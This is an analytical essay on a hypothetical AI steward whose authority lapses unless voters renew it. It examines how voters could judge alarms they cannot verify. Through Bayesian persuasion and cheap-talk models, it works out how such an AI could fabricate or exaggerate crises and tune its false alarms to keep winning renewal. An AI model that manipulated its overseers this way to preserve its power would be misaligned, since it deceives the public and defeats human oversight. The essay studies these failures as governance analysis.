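# When only the AI steward can tell whether a crisis is real

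## The steward, its mandate and the renewal vote

Suppose that a superintelligent AI has authority to protect civilization from grave dangers, and that this authority lapses every five years unless a worldwide vote renews it. Three weeks before the next vote, the AI announces that a small group has engineered a virus that could kill 300 million people, and that stopping it will take another five years of AI control over laboratories and borders. The AI owns the air samplers that detected the virus, the machines that sequenced it, the model that produced the death estimate and the archive of raw data. Anyone who doubts the announcement can ask for more evidence, but the AI will supply it from the same sources.

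A *steward* is a superintelligent AI with delegated authority to protect civilization from grave dangers. Its *mandate* is that grant of authority, which is limited in scope and time. The mandate lapses unless humans renew it in a scheduled *renewal vote*. An *alarm* is the steward's public claim that a grave emergency exists. No such system exists today. In the closest proposals, the vote is meant to let people take their power back. How well can it do that if they know only what the steward shows them, and what would make it work better?

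### Proposals for a temporary guardian

The idea of a powerful AI that takes charge temporarily is at least fifteen years old. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) argued for a machine "somewhat above the human level" (as humans are above apes) that would keep order while humanity worked out how to create much greater intelligences safely. The AI Nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance, online and in the physical world, and would control a huge force of robots. Its built-in goals would include blocking any technology that threatened its work and handing control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is arbitrary. If the hard problems are still unsolved by then, one option he mentions is to relaunch the Nanny for another couple of centuries, though he leaves open who would decide that. In *Should humanity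 build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), he also allowed for a version that would hold back the Singularity (the runaway growth of machine intelligence past the human level) forever.

Instead of a vote, the 2011 design gives the Nanny a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. The Nanny itself would have to estimate whether they would oppose it, and the rule does not require it to tell them what it plans to do.

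One of Goertzel's premises is that people will become less and less able to monitor the world's technology and prevent disasters themselves. This is a reason to want a steward, but equally a reason to doubt that voters could check one. Voters might still manage it, because checking a specific claim is usually easier than watching the whole world for trouble. For example, an outside laboratory that could never have found the virus might still confirm it from a sample, but someone would have to provide that sample.

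Goertzel calls his own proposal odious. He answers only "Oops" to the objection that someone might spot a fatal flaw just after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake. A renewal vote is the obvious remedy. A reader suggested something like it in reply to Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a research note on whether a person who took over the world with AI's help might do more harm than an AI that did so alone. The reader imagined a guardian AI serving as a branch of a world government for a fixed term, after which humanity could reassess it, elect a different model or drop the system. Another participant liked that people could appoint an AI whose mind stays the same throughout its term, so that power could not corrupt it. That may be true, but such an AI could still start out with the wrong aims.

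Lucas Assis, an independent researcher, proposes a constitutional scheme with a much shorter term. Emergency authority needs a two-thirds vote of two separate bodies, and everyone who votes yes gives up their institutional posts pending the outcome. A randomly chosen holder, possibly an AI, then governs for exactly 72 hours and cannot extend the term. Someone must still decide whether the crisis is real, but Assis has not yet set the thresholds for what counts as an existential crisis, and he concedes that the scheme's success depends on them.

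The most exact definition comes from Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, who makes no claim that the arrangement is feasible or desirable. What he calls bounded superintelligent authority has to meet five conditions:

1. An artificial system substantially more capable than any human or human institution, across a broad range of matters relevant to governing, occupies a defined role in a structure with several levels of government.
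2. A constitution confines its authority to a stated domain. Rost's examples are resolving coordination failures, monitoring existential risks and verifying compliance with treaties.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything outside that domain.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role through override procedures written into the constitution.
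5. The arrangement must go through reauthorization at regular intervals.

Reauthorization is awkward when the AI's job is to monitor existential risks, because the people who must decide whether to reauthorize it have delegated the work that would inform their decision.

If people have only an override, the AI stays in office until they use it, but a mandate that requires reauthorization ends unless they renew it. Under reauthorization, the steward therefore has to persuade undecided people in order to stay, and raising an alarm is one way to do so.

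All of this assumes an AI that at least tries to do its job, which Rost acknowledges is implicit in his definition. This is a large assumption. *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a fully friendly superintelligence, the task the Nanny was supposed to allow more time for. Even if the assumption holds, the vote is still a problem. A steward that sincerely wants to protect civilization may also believe that civilization is safer with the steward in office, and slant its reports accordingly.

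### What a renewal vote asks of voters

Democracies already delegate power to experts whom few citizens can follow. Rost takes central banks as the most developed case. Legislators, with help from staff economists, can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders about it and replace them. The bank knows more about monetary policy than its overseers, but they know enough to tell success from failure. Rost makes a similar point about the Roman dictatorship, an emergency office with a strict six-month limit. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. On Rost's account, such men kept to their terms because their community could watch them, judge them and punish them for overstaying.

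Rost argues that when an agent is radically more capable than the public it serves, the relationship between them may reverse. The agent understands the public far better than the public understands it, and it can anticipate and shape the measures by which people would judge its record. He adds that checks which normally work independently then tend to fail together. A crisis makes this worse because it creates pressure to let the AI act beyond its mandate, and if the AI succeeds, people are likely to approve its actions afterward. Rost classes the failures of accountability among the problems that technical progress, such as better tools for reading an AI's reasoning, could in principle fix, but he warns that this classification may be too optimistic.

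A milder form of the problem exists now. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, setting out how they should think and behave. In it, Anthropic says humans cannot yet verify whether an AI's values and capabilities are good enough to trust its judgment with a given set of powers. Anthropic also accepts that people can sensibly rely on sources they cannot easily check, such as a good doctor, provided the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is. Voters who see only the steward's evidence may fail the second condition even when the steward is honest, since they would trust it just as much if it were not.

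The virus announcement could reflect any of three situations. In a *genuine emergency*, the virus exists and, as the steward claims, will kill about 300 million people if nobody stops it. In an *exaggerated emergency*, the virus exists but the steward overstates the danger, because the virus spreads poorly and the likely toll is nearer 30,000. In a *fabricated emergency*, there is no group and no virus, and the steward wrote the genome in the archive.

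These labels depend on whether the claim matches the facts, whatever the steward's motive. A contaminated sample could lead a steward to raise the alarm in good faith, and people would still be voting on a virus that wasn't there. Exaggeration is in one respect harder to catch than fabrication. If an outside laboratory obtained a sample, a fabricated emergency would probably be exposed, but in the exaggerated case the laboratory would find a virus and truthfully report it, lending support to a death toll it had never examined.

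An alarm just before a vote also combines two claims that voters need to judge separately: that the danger exists, and that meeting it requires renewing the mandate. Even if the virus is as deadly as the steward claims, national health agencies might already have a working vaccine, a six-month extension covering only laboratories might be enough, or a different AI might do the job equally well. Voters might also have good reason to renew in a year with no alarm, if they think the steward's routine work prevents dangers from arising.

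A voter who is 80% sure that the danger exists, and 60% sure that only renewal can meet it if it does, should put the chance that both claims are true at 48%, which is less than even. The two claims also need different evidence. A sample can be strong evidence that a virus exists, but judging whether renewal is needed requires a forecast of what would happen without the steward, which a sample can't provide. Renewal might even be needed because, after twenty years in which the steward ran every laboratory, people can no longer run one.

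### Prior, posterior and the running example

Bayes' rule is the standard method in probability theory for working out how far voters should change their belief in response to a report they cannot check. It starts from the *prior*, the voters' probability that a crisis is real before they hear the steward's report, and yields the *posterior*, their probability afterwards. The change depends on how much more likely the report would be if the crisis were real than if it were not.

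A village flood watch shows how it works. Suppose the river floods in 10 springs out of 100. The watchman rings his bell in 9 of those 10 springs, and also in 18 of the 90 springs without a flood, because he is nervous or the light is bad. His *false-alarm rate*, the share of periods without a crisis in which an alarm nevertheless goes up, is 18 out of 90, or 20%. Over the century the villagers hear the bell in 27 springs, and a flood follows in 9 of them. When the bell rings, then, they should raise their estimate from 10% to about 33%. In symbols, with odds in place of percentages:

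posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the report if the crisis is real ÷ chance of the report if it is not)

Here the prior odds of a flood are 1 to 9 and the bell is 4.5 times as likely to ring in a flood spring as in a dry one, so the posterior odds are 1 to 2. If the watchman rang equally often in both kinds of spring, the fraction would equal one and the bell would not change the odds. The villagers can work out the fraction because they can check every year whether the river flooded.

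From here on, discussion of the steward uses one example with invented numbers. Voters hold a renewal vote every five years. Before the steward reports, they think there is a 30% chance that a grave crisis is under way. They prefer to renew the mandate if they think the chance is at least 50%, and otherwise they let it lapse. That 50% is their *renewal threshold*.

The threshold reflects how voters weigh two possible mistakes. Let L be the harm of letting the mandate lapse during a real crisis, and C the harm of renewing it when there is no crisis. Renewal is the better choice when the probability of a crisis exceeds C ÷ (C + L), so a threshold of 50% means that voters consider the mistakes equally bad. Voters might instead consider a lapse much worse, since it could kill hundreds of millions of people. If they think it nine times as bad as a needless renewal, their threshold drops to 10%.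 That is below their prior of 30%, so they would renew every time, even without hearing an alarm, and the vote would be a formality. The vote can go either way only if voters also consider needless renewal a serious harm, for instance because each additional term makes it harder to take the power back.

A prior of 30% is high for any given five years, though a society that gave a machine this much authority presumably did so because it expected such crises often. The example also simplifies by treating the electorate as a single careful reasoner and by counting an exaggerated emergency, like a fabricated one, as no grave crisis. It assumes in the steward's favor that renewal is needed whenever the crisis is real, so the only dispute is whether a grave crisis exists. Without a report, voters who put the probability of a grave crisis at 30% would let the mandate lapse. To win renewal, the steward's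 report has to raise that probability by at least 20 percentage points.

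## How one system comes to control monitoring, forecasting and evidence

The villagers can check the flood watchman's warning by walking down to the river, but voters have no similar way to check a report of an engineered virus, because the steward runs the samplers, the model and the archive. This is an *epistemic monopoly*, in which one party controls every practical means of finding out whether a claim is true. The monopoly holds even if the law allows citizens to build their own air samplers, because they could not get a worldwide network running in the three weeks before the vote.

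News of a danger reaches the public through three channels. Monitoring produces observations, forecasting turns them into a probability of disaster, and the evidence channel holds the records people use to check claims.

### What people could still check

Whoever owns the sensors and decides what they record controls monitoring. If the samplers save only the readings that look dangerous, nobody can later work out how often harmless air produces a similar reading. Human institutions that had lost control of monitoring but kept their own forecasters and copies of the records could still test whether the steward's readings were consistent. For instance, they could check whether a virus that supposedly passed through an airport also turned up where the passengers landed. But a superintelligent steward that wanted to invent readings could presumably invent consistent ones. Doctors would still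 notice sick patients, but nobody has caught the virus in the example yet.

Forecasting is controlled by whoever turns observations into probabilities and whoever picks the questions. If people had lost control of forecasting alone, an outside laboratory could still take a sample from its own equipment and measure how well the virus spreads. That measurement would not be enough to predict the death toll, which also depends on travel, immunity and how governments respond. But people could still check the inputs to the steward's model, and might find that its figure for how many others each patient infects is six when the laboratory's results suggest one.

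Whoever stores the records controls the evidence channel and can select from the records or forge new ones. A system that can design a virus can also write a convincing sequencing file with the right dates. People who had lost only the archive could still make new readings and forecasts, but they would have no history to compare them with. They could not tell, for example, whether a genetic fragment they had just detected had been turning up harmlessly for ten years.

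Losing all three channels is worse than the separate losses suggest, because people use each channel to check the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel that people control has an independent 50% chance of exposing the fabricated virus. People would then expose it 87.5% of the time with three channels, 75% with two, 50% with one, and 0% with none. Giving up the first channel lowers the chance of exposure by 12.5 percentage points, but giving up the last lowers it by 50. A government that looked at each handover on its own would see little harm in the early ones. Real channels also depend on each other, since even an excellent forecaster is not much use without observations.

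Economists would call the voters a principal and the steward an agent, because the voters delegate work to a steward who knows more about it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this theory to AI. The paper distinguishes hidden information, which the agent has and the principal lacks, from hidden action, which the agent takes unseen. In its example, a mine owner can't see how hard a miner works. Hard work leads to a rich find two times in three, and shirking one time in three. A fixed wage gives the miner no reason to work hard, but a $100 bonus for a rich find does, and it raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

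The bonus works because the owner can see the gold. Under an epistemic monopoly, the miner also owns the only scales.

Keeping formal access to the steward's data would not necessarily help. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) warns that monitoring might not be effective for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. A human agency could have the right to inspect every reading but have time to look at only a few.

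### How far forecasting has moved to machines

People can compare AI with humans most easily today in forecasting, because tournaments score both on the same questions. On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. One question, fairly close to a steward's work, asked whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. The cup covers only about four months, though, and its human entrants may not be the world's best.

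In a tougher comparison, the ten best bots compete against ten professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus, the platform that runs the cup. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake these professionals by mid-2027. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, and Metaculus put their lead at 1.25 by spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a lead of 0.26, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer, down from nine in the spring.

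In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats.

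Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction platforms and include the current market price, which reflects what many traders already believe. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus (2026) found none of 527 human and AI forecasters that beat the price they were given. A forecaster could therefore do well on these questions largely by copying the price. Under an epistemic monopoly, copying the price would not help, because traders would know only what the steward had told them.

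Together, the results suggest that the best human forecasters no longer have a dependable lead on public questions that resolve within months. A superintelligent steward would presumably be well ahead of them. But a crisis claim also requires other kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists several that AI has not yet been shown to do well, including long-term forecasts and conditional ones, which predict what will happen if something else does. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions.

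"How many people will die if the mandate lapses?" is a conditional question, and even a correct answer could mislead voters. They are more likely to let the mandate lapse when the danger looks small, so deaths after a lapse might be low on average even if a lapse during a real crisis would be a catastrophe. Voters need a causal forecast, which compares the same danger with and without the steward. Nobody can rerun the real world to score such a forecast, so the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what happens. This may show whether an AI can reason about causes in the game, but not whether a steward's forecast about the virus is right.

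Today's AI forecasters also depend on other people's monitoring. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Electoral officials and church staff had produced that information for their own purposes. People can also still compare the forecasters with one another. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, along with the AI systems' stated reasons. If every forecaster had to work from the steward's data, such a comparison could show several probabilities based on the same false reading.

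### How the monopoly can form without bad intent

An AI steward can gain this control just by being better and cheaper, without plotting to blind the public. The Hindustan Times reports that a human superforecast costs over $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the AI company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A health ministry with a fixed budget would have trouble defending the human forecast, especially once it is also less accurate. The reason to keep it is that somebody might one day need it as a check, which makes it easy to cut when money is short.

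Rost describes how legislatures could take such decisions repeatedly, seeing the AI do better in its original domain and delegating another to it through ordinary democratic procedures. Each step is reasonable and lawful, but together they hollow out the institutions below. He adds that the boundaries between domains are fuzzy, so an AI that can detect how problems connect has an incentive to widen its role in the name of coordination. Tracking a virus, for example, takes airline records, then hospital records, then laboratories' purchase histories. Rost suggests rigid constitutional limits against gradual delegation and an independent body to rule on boundaries. In some years, however, rigid limits would mean turning down a service that saves lives.

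Forecasting skill probably disappears along with the funding. Human forecasters already use AI for much of their research. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes FutureSearch's cofounder saying that the company's own superforecaster knows "he's not secure in his job" in the medium term. If agencies stop hiring beginners, in twenty years few people may have ever made a serious forecast without a machine. A parliament could not restore that experience in one session, as it could a budget.

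There is some evidence against a monopoly in forecasting, at least for now. One man in Texas, Jeffrey Liang, built the bot that won the Metaculus Cup. He estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Good forecasting software may be cheap to duplicate, which would help anyone who wanted a rival AI to check the steward's claims. Sensors, laboratories and long archives are much harder to duplicate. If that pattern holds, a society that can afford to protect only some of its independence should fund its own observations and records first.

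Secrecy can keep outsiders from checking a steward's claim even when they have plenty of money and skill. If the steward reports a dangerous new virus, publishing the genome would let other laboratories check the report, but it might also let someone build the virus. An honest steward would have good reason to withhold the genome, and one that had made up the virus would withhold it too and give the same reason, so voters learn almost nothing from the refusal. Letting a few inspectors see a sample would help, but they would not be independent if the steward also decided who was safe to admit.

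### Five ways to judge an expert

People routinely rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. The philosopher John Hardwig called this reliance blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons for the conclusion. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) replies that people can lack an expert's reasons and still have good reasons to think the expert has some. A juror who didn't see the crime can find out whether the witness was there and how good her eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use to choose between two rival experts. Voters judging an AI steward may have no rival to compare it with, which makes several of these kinds of evidence less useful.

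Goldman begins with the experts' arguments. He calls a statement esoteric if a layperson can't check it from personal knowledge, and exoteric if it lies outside the field and a layperson may be able to check it, immediately or later. Experts argue largely in esoteric statements, so the audience mostly has to judge how they answer each other. If one expert rebuts everything her rival offers and the rival never rebuts her, she probably knows more. Goldman admits that this inference is delicate, because well-coached speakers can seem better informed than they are.

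A steward would win the debate whether or not the virus existed. Voters would be right to conclude that the steward knows more than the human epidemiologist on the other side, but wrong to conclude that it is therefore probably telling the truth, because that assumes it says what it believes.

The next kind of evidence is agreement among other experts. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so an outsider learns nothing new by counting them. In the running example, suppose voters think the steward's alarm is twice as likely in a real crisis as in a quiet period. Hearing it raises their estimate of the chance of a real crisis from 30% to about 46%, just short of the 50% at which they would renew the steward's mandate. Then a health agency announces that it agrees. If the agency has tested its own samples, and its agreement is also twice as likely in a real crisis,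 voters should raise their estimate to about 63% and renew. If the agency has only read the steward's files and would have agreed either way, they should stay at 46% and let the mandate lapse.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general. A follower's agreement can count as evidence if the follower can spot a bad claim and is willing to say so. An agency that has rejected the steward's reports before gives voters more information when it accepts one. But the agency needs enough skill to find the errors, and it may have lost that skill because of the steward's success.

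Voters could also turn to what Goldman calls meta-experts, who assess other experts and award credentials. Goldman assumes that meta-experts certify people who have mastered the methods and facts the meta-experts consider fundamental. A human panel could certify that the steward knows everything a good virologist knows, but it couldn't certify the ability beyond its own that produced the death estimate. Examiners might instead inspect the steward's internal workings for signs of dishonesty, but the usefulness of this check depends on how well such inspection works.

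An expert's interests and biases are easier for ordinary people to think about than the technical evidence. They don't need to understand virology to notice that an alarm before a vote helps the steward stay in office. With a human expert, they could also look at income, career and friends, but a steward may have none of these, and its motive may be sincere. Voters who know about the motive have reason to be careful, but they still don't know how much to discount the report. If they discount it heavily, they may ignore a genuine emergency.

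The last kind of evidence is the expert's track record, which could be quite informative for routine work. When the steward predicts that flu will peak in February, hospitals can see whether it does, so laypeople can check the forecast without understanding how it was made. Ten years of accurate flu forecasts would show that the steward is competent and that it tells the truth when little depends on the answer. They would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves when an alarm could decide its future. Judging it by past alarms is harder still, because its own response may have changed the outcome.

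### When the checks fail together

All five tests are meant to work around laypeople's inability to follow the expert's reasoning. Better tools might let them follow a steward's reasoning, but for Rost that depends on why they can't. Reasoning is *opaque* if people lack the access or tools to see it, which better engineering might fix. It is *incomprehensible* if human minds could not follow it even with full access.

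His example of mere opacity is COMPAS, a program that estimated how likely offenders were to reoffend. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in sentencing, with mandatory warnings about its limits. It was a simple statistical model, but people couldn't examine it because the developer claimed trade secrecy. By contrast, anyone with enough patience can follow a 200-page judicial opinion, because the judge who wrote it thinks in roughly the way her readers do.

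Rost expects a superintelligent authority to be incomprehensible as a rule. If its advantage comes from mental operations that humans can't perform, forcing it to reason in human terms would lose that advantage. This seems too sweeping for a steward's alarm. The steward might find the virus by a method nobody can follow, but a technician with a sample could still confirm that the virus exists. A sample can't confirm the estimate of deaths or the claim that only renewal can prevent them, so incomprehensibility is a bigger problem for the estimate and a bigger one still for the claim about renewal.

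Rost's claim that the checks fail together starts from three parts of accountability. Transparency lets people see what an institution does and why, answerability makes it justify its decisions to a suitable body, and sanctions impose consequences for doing badly. In a central bank these can fail separately, since legislators can still question and replace a governor who explains policy poorly. With a radically superior AI, the published files mean little to the people who read them, and a legislature can't tell a good answer from a bad one or know when a sanction is due. All three parts depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the AI, so they weaken together when the overseers lose that ability.

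This is the same problem as losing three channels at once, so more hearings or reports wouldn't help much if nobody could judge their contents. Rost does regard sanctions as the most tractable of the three, provided the AI can't get around them. A renewal vote fits that description well, because the mandate ends by default even if no voter understands the steward's case, as long as the steward obeys the result. But voters who don't understand the case can't end the mandate for the right reasons.

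Rost takes his standards from democratic theories that require citizens to understand and contest power, applies them to something defined as beyond human understanding, and finds that it fails. This could suggest that he rigged the result. He replies first that the same framework gives mixed results for existing institutions, whereas a rigged one would fail them all. For example, central banks largely pass on accountability, and algorithmic sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. He also argues that it is better to state the framework's commitments openly and to ask, for each failure, whether the fault lies with the AI's role or with the theory.

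The mixed results show that the framework can distinguish between human institutions. They don't show that any superintelligent authority could pass, and the requirement that citizens be able to follow its reasons does seem to make failure nearly certain from the start. The objection is weaker against the finding that accountability fails, because that finding doesn't depend on a particular theory of democracy. Even someone who cared only about an authority's results would need a way to find out what they were.

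Rost also considers that position and calls it the strongest case for AI government. He answers that people would need measures of success, and the AI might be the only one able to tell whether those measures were any good. For the virus, the obvious measure is the number of deaths the steward prevented, which would come from the steward's own model.

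## Why an alarm does not tell voters which kind of emergency they face

The steward's alarm should make people more worried only if the steward is more likely to raise it in a crisis than in a quiet period. A frightening death toll or a thousand pages of sequencing data gives them no further reason to worry if the steward would have produced the same material without a crisis.

The watchman's reliability depends on his eyesight and nerves, but the steward can choose how reliable to be. It presumably knows whether the virus exists, so it can decide how often to raise the alarm in real crises and how often in quiet periods. These two frequencies are its *reporting policy*. Voters who know the policy should believe every alarm if the steward raises one only in real crises, and ignore them all if it raises one before every vote. But the announcement about the virus could read the same under either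 policy, and under an epistemic monopoly the announcement is the only evidence people have.

### A prosecutor's method applied to the vote

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that someone who always wants the same answer can often get it from a perfectly rational listener who knows this. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and by law must report the full result. The investigation that suits him best points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent.

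In the running example, which uses the same numbers, voters start with a 30% prior that there is a crisis and renew the mandate if they think the chance is at least 50%. Suppose the steward always raises the alarm in a crisis and also raises it in 3/7 of quiet periods. Over 100 votes, there are 30 crises and 70 quiet periods, so the steward raises 30 genuine alarms and 30 false ones. Voters who hear an alarm therefore put the chance of a crisis at 50%, and they renew. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that people who are indifferent do what the sender wants, but if voters required slightly more than 50%, the steward could raise 29 false alarms instead of 30 and lose only one renewal. In the 40 votes without an alarm, voters correctly let the mandate lapse.

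The voters know the policy and why the steward chose it, and they still renew 60 times in 100 without making any error in reasoning. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) explains that a rational listener's posterior must on average equal the prior, because anyone who expected a report to raise their estimate on average should have raised it already. Here the voters put the chance of a crisis at 50% in 60 votes and at zero in the other 40, which averages to their prior of 30%. The steward can't make voters more worried on average, but it doesn't need to, because it would lose a vote at 30% just as surely as at zero. It therefore lets their estimate fall to zero in 40 votes so that it can raise the estimate to the 50% threshold in the other 60.

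Under this policy, the steward announces every real crisis, so voters can rely completely on its silence. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare a similar case to a car salesman who frankly tells some customers that a car is wrong for them, which makes the others more willing to buy. Anyone who judged the steward only by whether it missed a crisis would find a perfect record.

The voters, however, are no better off than if the steward had never reported at all. Without its reports, they would let the mandate lapse every time and be wrong in the 30 crises. With its reports, they get every crisis right but renew needlessly in 30 quiet periods, and they consider the two mistakes equally bad. If the steward had been honest, the voters would have made no mistakes, and it would have won 30 renewals instead of 60.

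The alarm also doesn't help voters tell an exaggerated emergency from a fabricated one. Suppose 21 of the 70 quiet periods contain a minor danger the steward could overstate, and the other 49 contain no danger. If the steward raises false alarms at the same rate in both, it will exaggerate 9 times and fabricate 21 times. Voters who hear an alarm should then put the chance that it is genuine at 50%, exaggerated at 15% and fabricated at 35%. The odds of exaggeration to fabrication are still 3 to 7, as before the alarm. A steward concerned that an outside laboratory might get a sample might prefer to exaggerate all 21 minor dangers and fabricate only 9 emergencies, and voters would still put the chance of a grave crisis at 50%.

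### How often the steward can win

Renewing the mandate does harm C if there is no crisis, and letting it lapse does harm L if there is one. If the probability of a crisis is p, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C for renewing and p × L for letting the mandate lapse. These are equal when p is C ÷ (C + L), which is the voters' renewal threshold.

The most renewals the steward can win follows from the rule about averages. Each renewal requires a posterior at or above the threshold, and posteriors can't go below zero to make room for more of them. So the share of votes that end in renewal, multiplied by the threshold, can't exceed the prior:

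maximum renewal rate = prior ÷ renewal threshold (or 100%, if that is lower)

To reach this maximum, the steward raises the alarm in every crisis and adds false alarms until an alarm is only just convincing enough.

Now suppose crises are much rarer, with a prior of 5%, and voters consider a lapse during a crisis nine times as bad as a needless renewal (L = 9C). The threshold is then 10%, and the steward can win half of all votes. Over 100 votes, it raises the alarm in the 5 crises and in 45 of the 95 quiet periods. Voters know that nine out of ten alarms are false, but they are still right to renew, because nine needless renewals do no more harm than one lapse in a crisis.

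| Prior | Renewal threshold | Maximum renewal rate | False-alarm rate that achieves it | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 47% | 90% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 43% | 50% |
| 30% | 90% | 33% | 5% | 10% |

At the maximum, the share of alarms that are false is always 100% minus the threshold. This is bad for the kind of society that would want a steward, because people who dread a catastrophe have a low threshold. They will rationally tolerate many false alarms, and the steward can use all of that tolerance.

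### If nobody can hold the steward to its policy

All of this assumes that the steward commits to a reporting policy that voters can see and then truthfully reports the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this assumption strong but defend it with cases where it roughly holds. The US Supreme Court requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favors the defendant. Medical journals accept a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone, and departing from the registered design makes a drug trial invalid. When a soft drink company runs a public taste test, customers see both the test and the result.

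In each case, an outsider can catch someone who breaks the rules, which nobody can do under an epistemic monopoly. The steward could publish a rule that it will raise the alarm only if its model estimates at least a one-in-three chance of a million deaths, but the steward also reports that estimate. In the 40 quiet periods when its policy requires silence, the steward loses office if it follows the policy and could keep office by raising one more alarm that nobody can check.

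Little questions the assumption even for human politics, arguing that models built on commitment have mostly produced technical insights and are poorly suited to explaining political campaigns, partisan media or lobbying. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of his MIT course, also says the assumption is often inappropriate. The 60% figure is still useful as a ceiling, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication can gain the sender more than the kind in their model.

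Without commitment, the steward's alarm is what economists call cheap talk, a message the sender can choose without expense or penalty, whatever the facts. In the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a better-informed sender sends a message, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Wolitzky notes that no message can convey anything in a yes-or-no choice if the sender wants the same action whatever the facts. If some announcement persuaded voters to renew, a steward that always wanted renewal would make it before every vote. The announcement would then be no more likely in a crisis than in a quiet period, so voters would have no reason to be persuaded by it.

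Voters therefore ignore every alarm and decide based on what they believed beforehand. With a prior of 30% and a threshold of 50%, they let the mandate lapse in all 100 cases, including the 30 real crises. They make as many mistakes as they did under the prosecutor's method, but now every mistake is a failure to respond to a real crisis. If their threshold were 10%, they would still ignore the alarms but would renew the mandate every time.

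The steward also does worse here. It gets no renewals, but would get 60 if an auditor could hold it to raising false alarms in only 3/7 of quiet periods. A steward may therefore volunteer for an audit because it is honest, or just because it wants people to believe more of its alarms. Voters would need to know what policy the auditor was enforcing.

One objection is that self-interested officials persuade people all the time. Little starts from the same puzzle and lists what can make persuasion possible again. One way is commitment. Another is letting listeners check the message, which an epistemic monopoly prevents. A sender may also value its reputation, but that helps only if people eventually find out whether it was right, and it can lead an adviser to say what the audience already believes. Sending the message may also require a sacrifice that only a sender with a true claim would accept.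 A steward might show that it was serious by giving up its claim to renewal while asking for help with the virus, but only if the voting rules allowed this. Finally, the steward and the voters may share some goals.

### A steward that cares how bad the danger is

One kind of steward always wants renewal, whether the virus will kill 300 million people or nobody. A more sympathetic one would want people to do more about a grave danger than about a slight one, but in each case somewhat more than they think right. This second steward can tell voters something about how grave the danger is, but less than one might hope.

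In the simplest version of Crawford and Sobel's model, applied here to a steward and voters, the severity of the danger is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Voters hear the steward's report, estimate the severity and choose a response to match, such as how much authority to grant. The steward wants a response that exceeds the true severity by a fixed amount, called its *bias*. The harm to each side grows with the square of the gap between the actual response and the one that side wants.

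The steward can't report the exact severity and be believed. If voters took its figures literally, a steward with a bias of 0.1 would report 0.5 when the truth was 0.4. Voters would know this and subtract 0.1, so the steward would add more, and so on. Instead, as Sobel and Crawford show, it can credibly report only which of several ranges the severity falls in. (Their proof contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, fixed without changing the theorem.)

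With two ranges, one can work out where the boundary x must fall. If voters hear that the severity is in the low range, they will estimate the midpoint, x ÷ 2. If they hear that it is in the high range, they will estimate (1 + x) ÷ 2. When the true severity is exactly at the boundary, the steward must be equally happy with both reports, or it would move some cases from one range to the other. Since it wants voters to respond as if the severity were x + bias, this point must be halfway between the two estimates. Solving for x gives:

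x = 0.5 − 2 × bias

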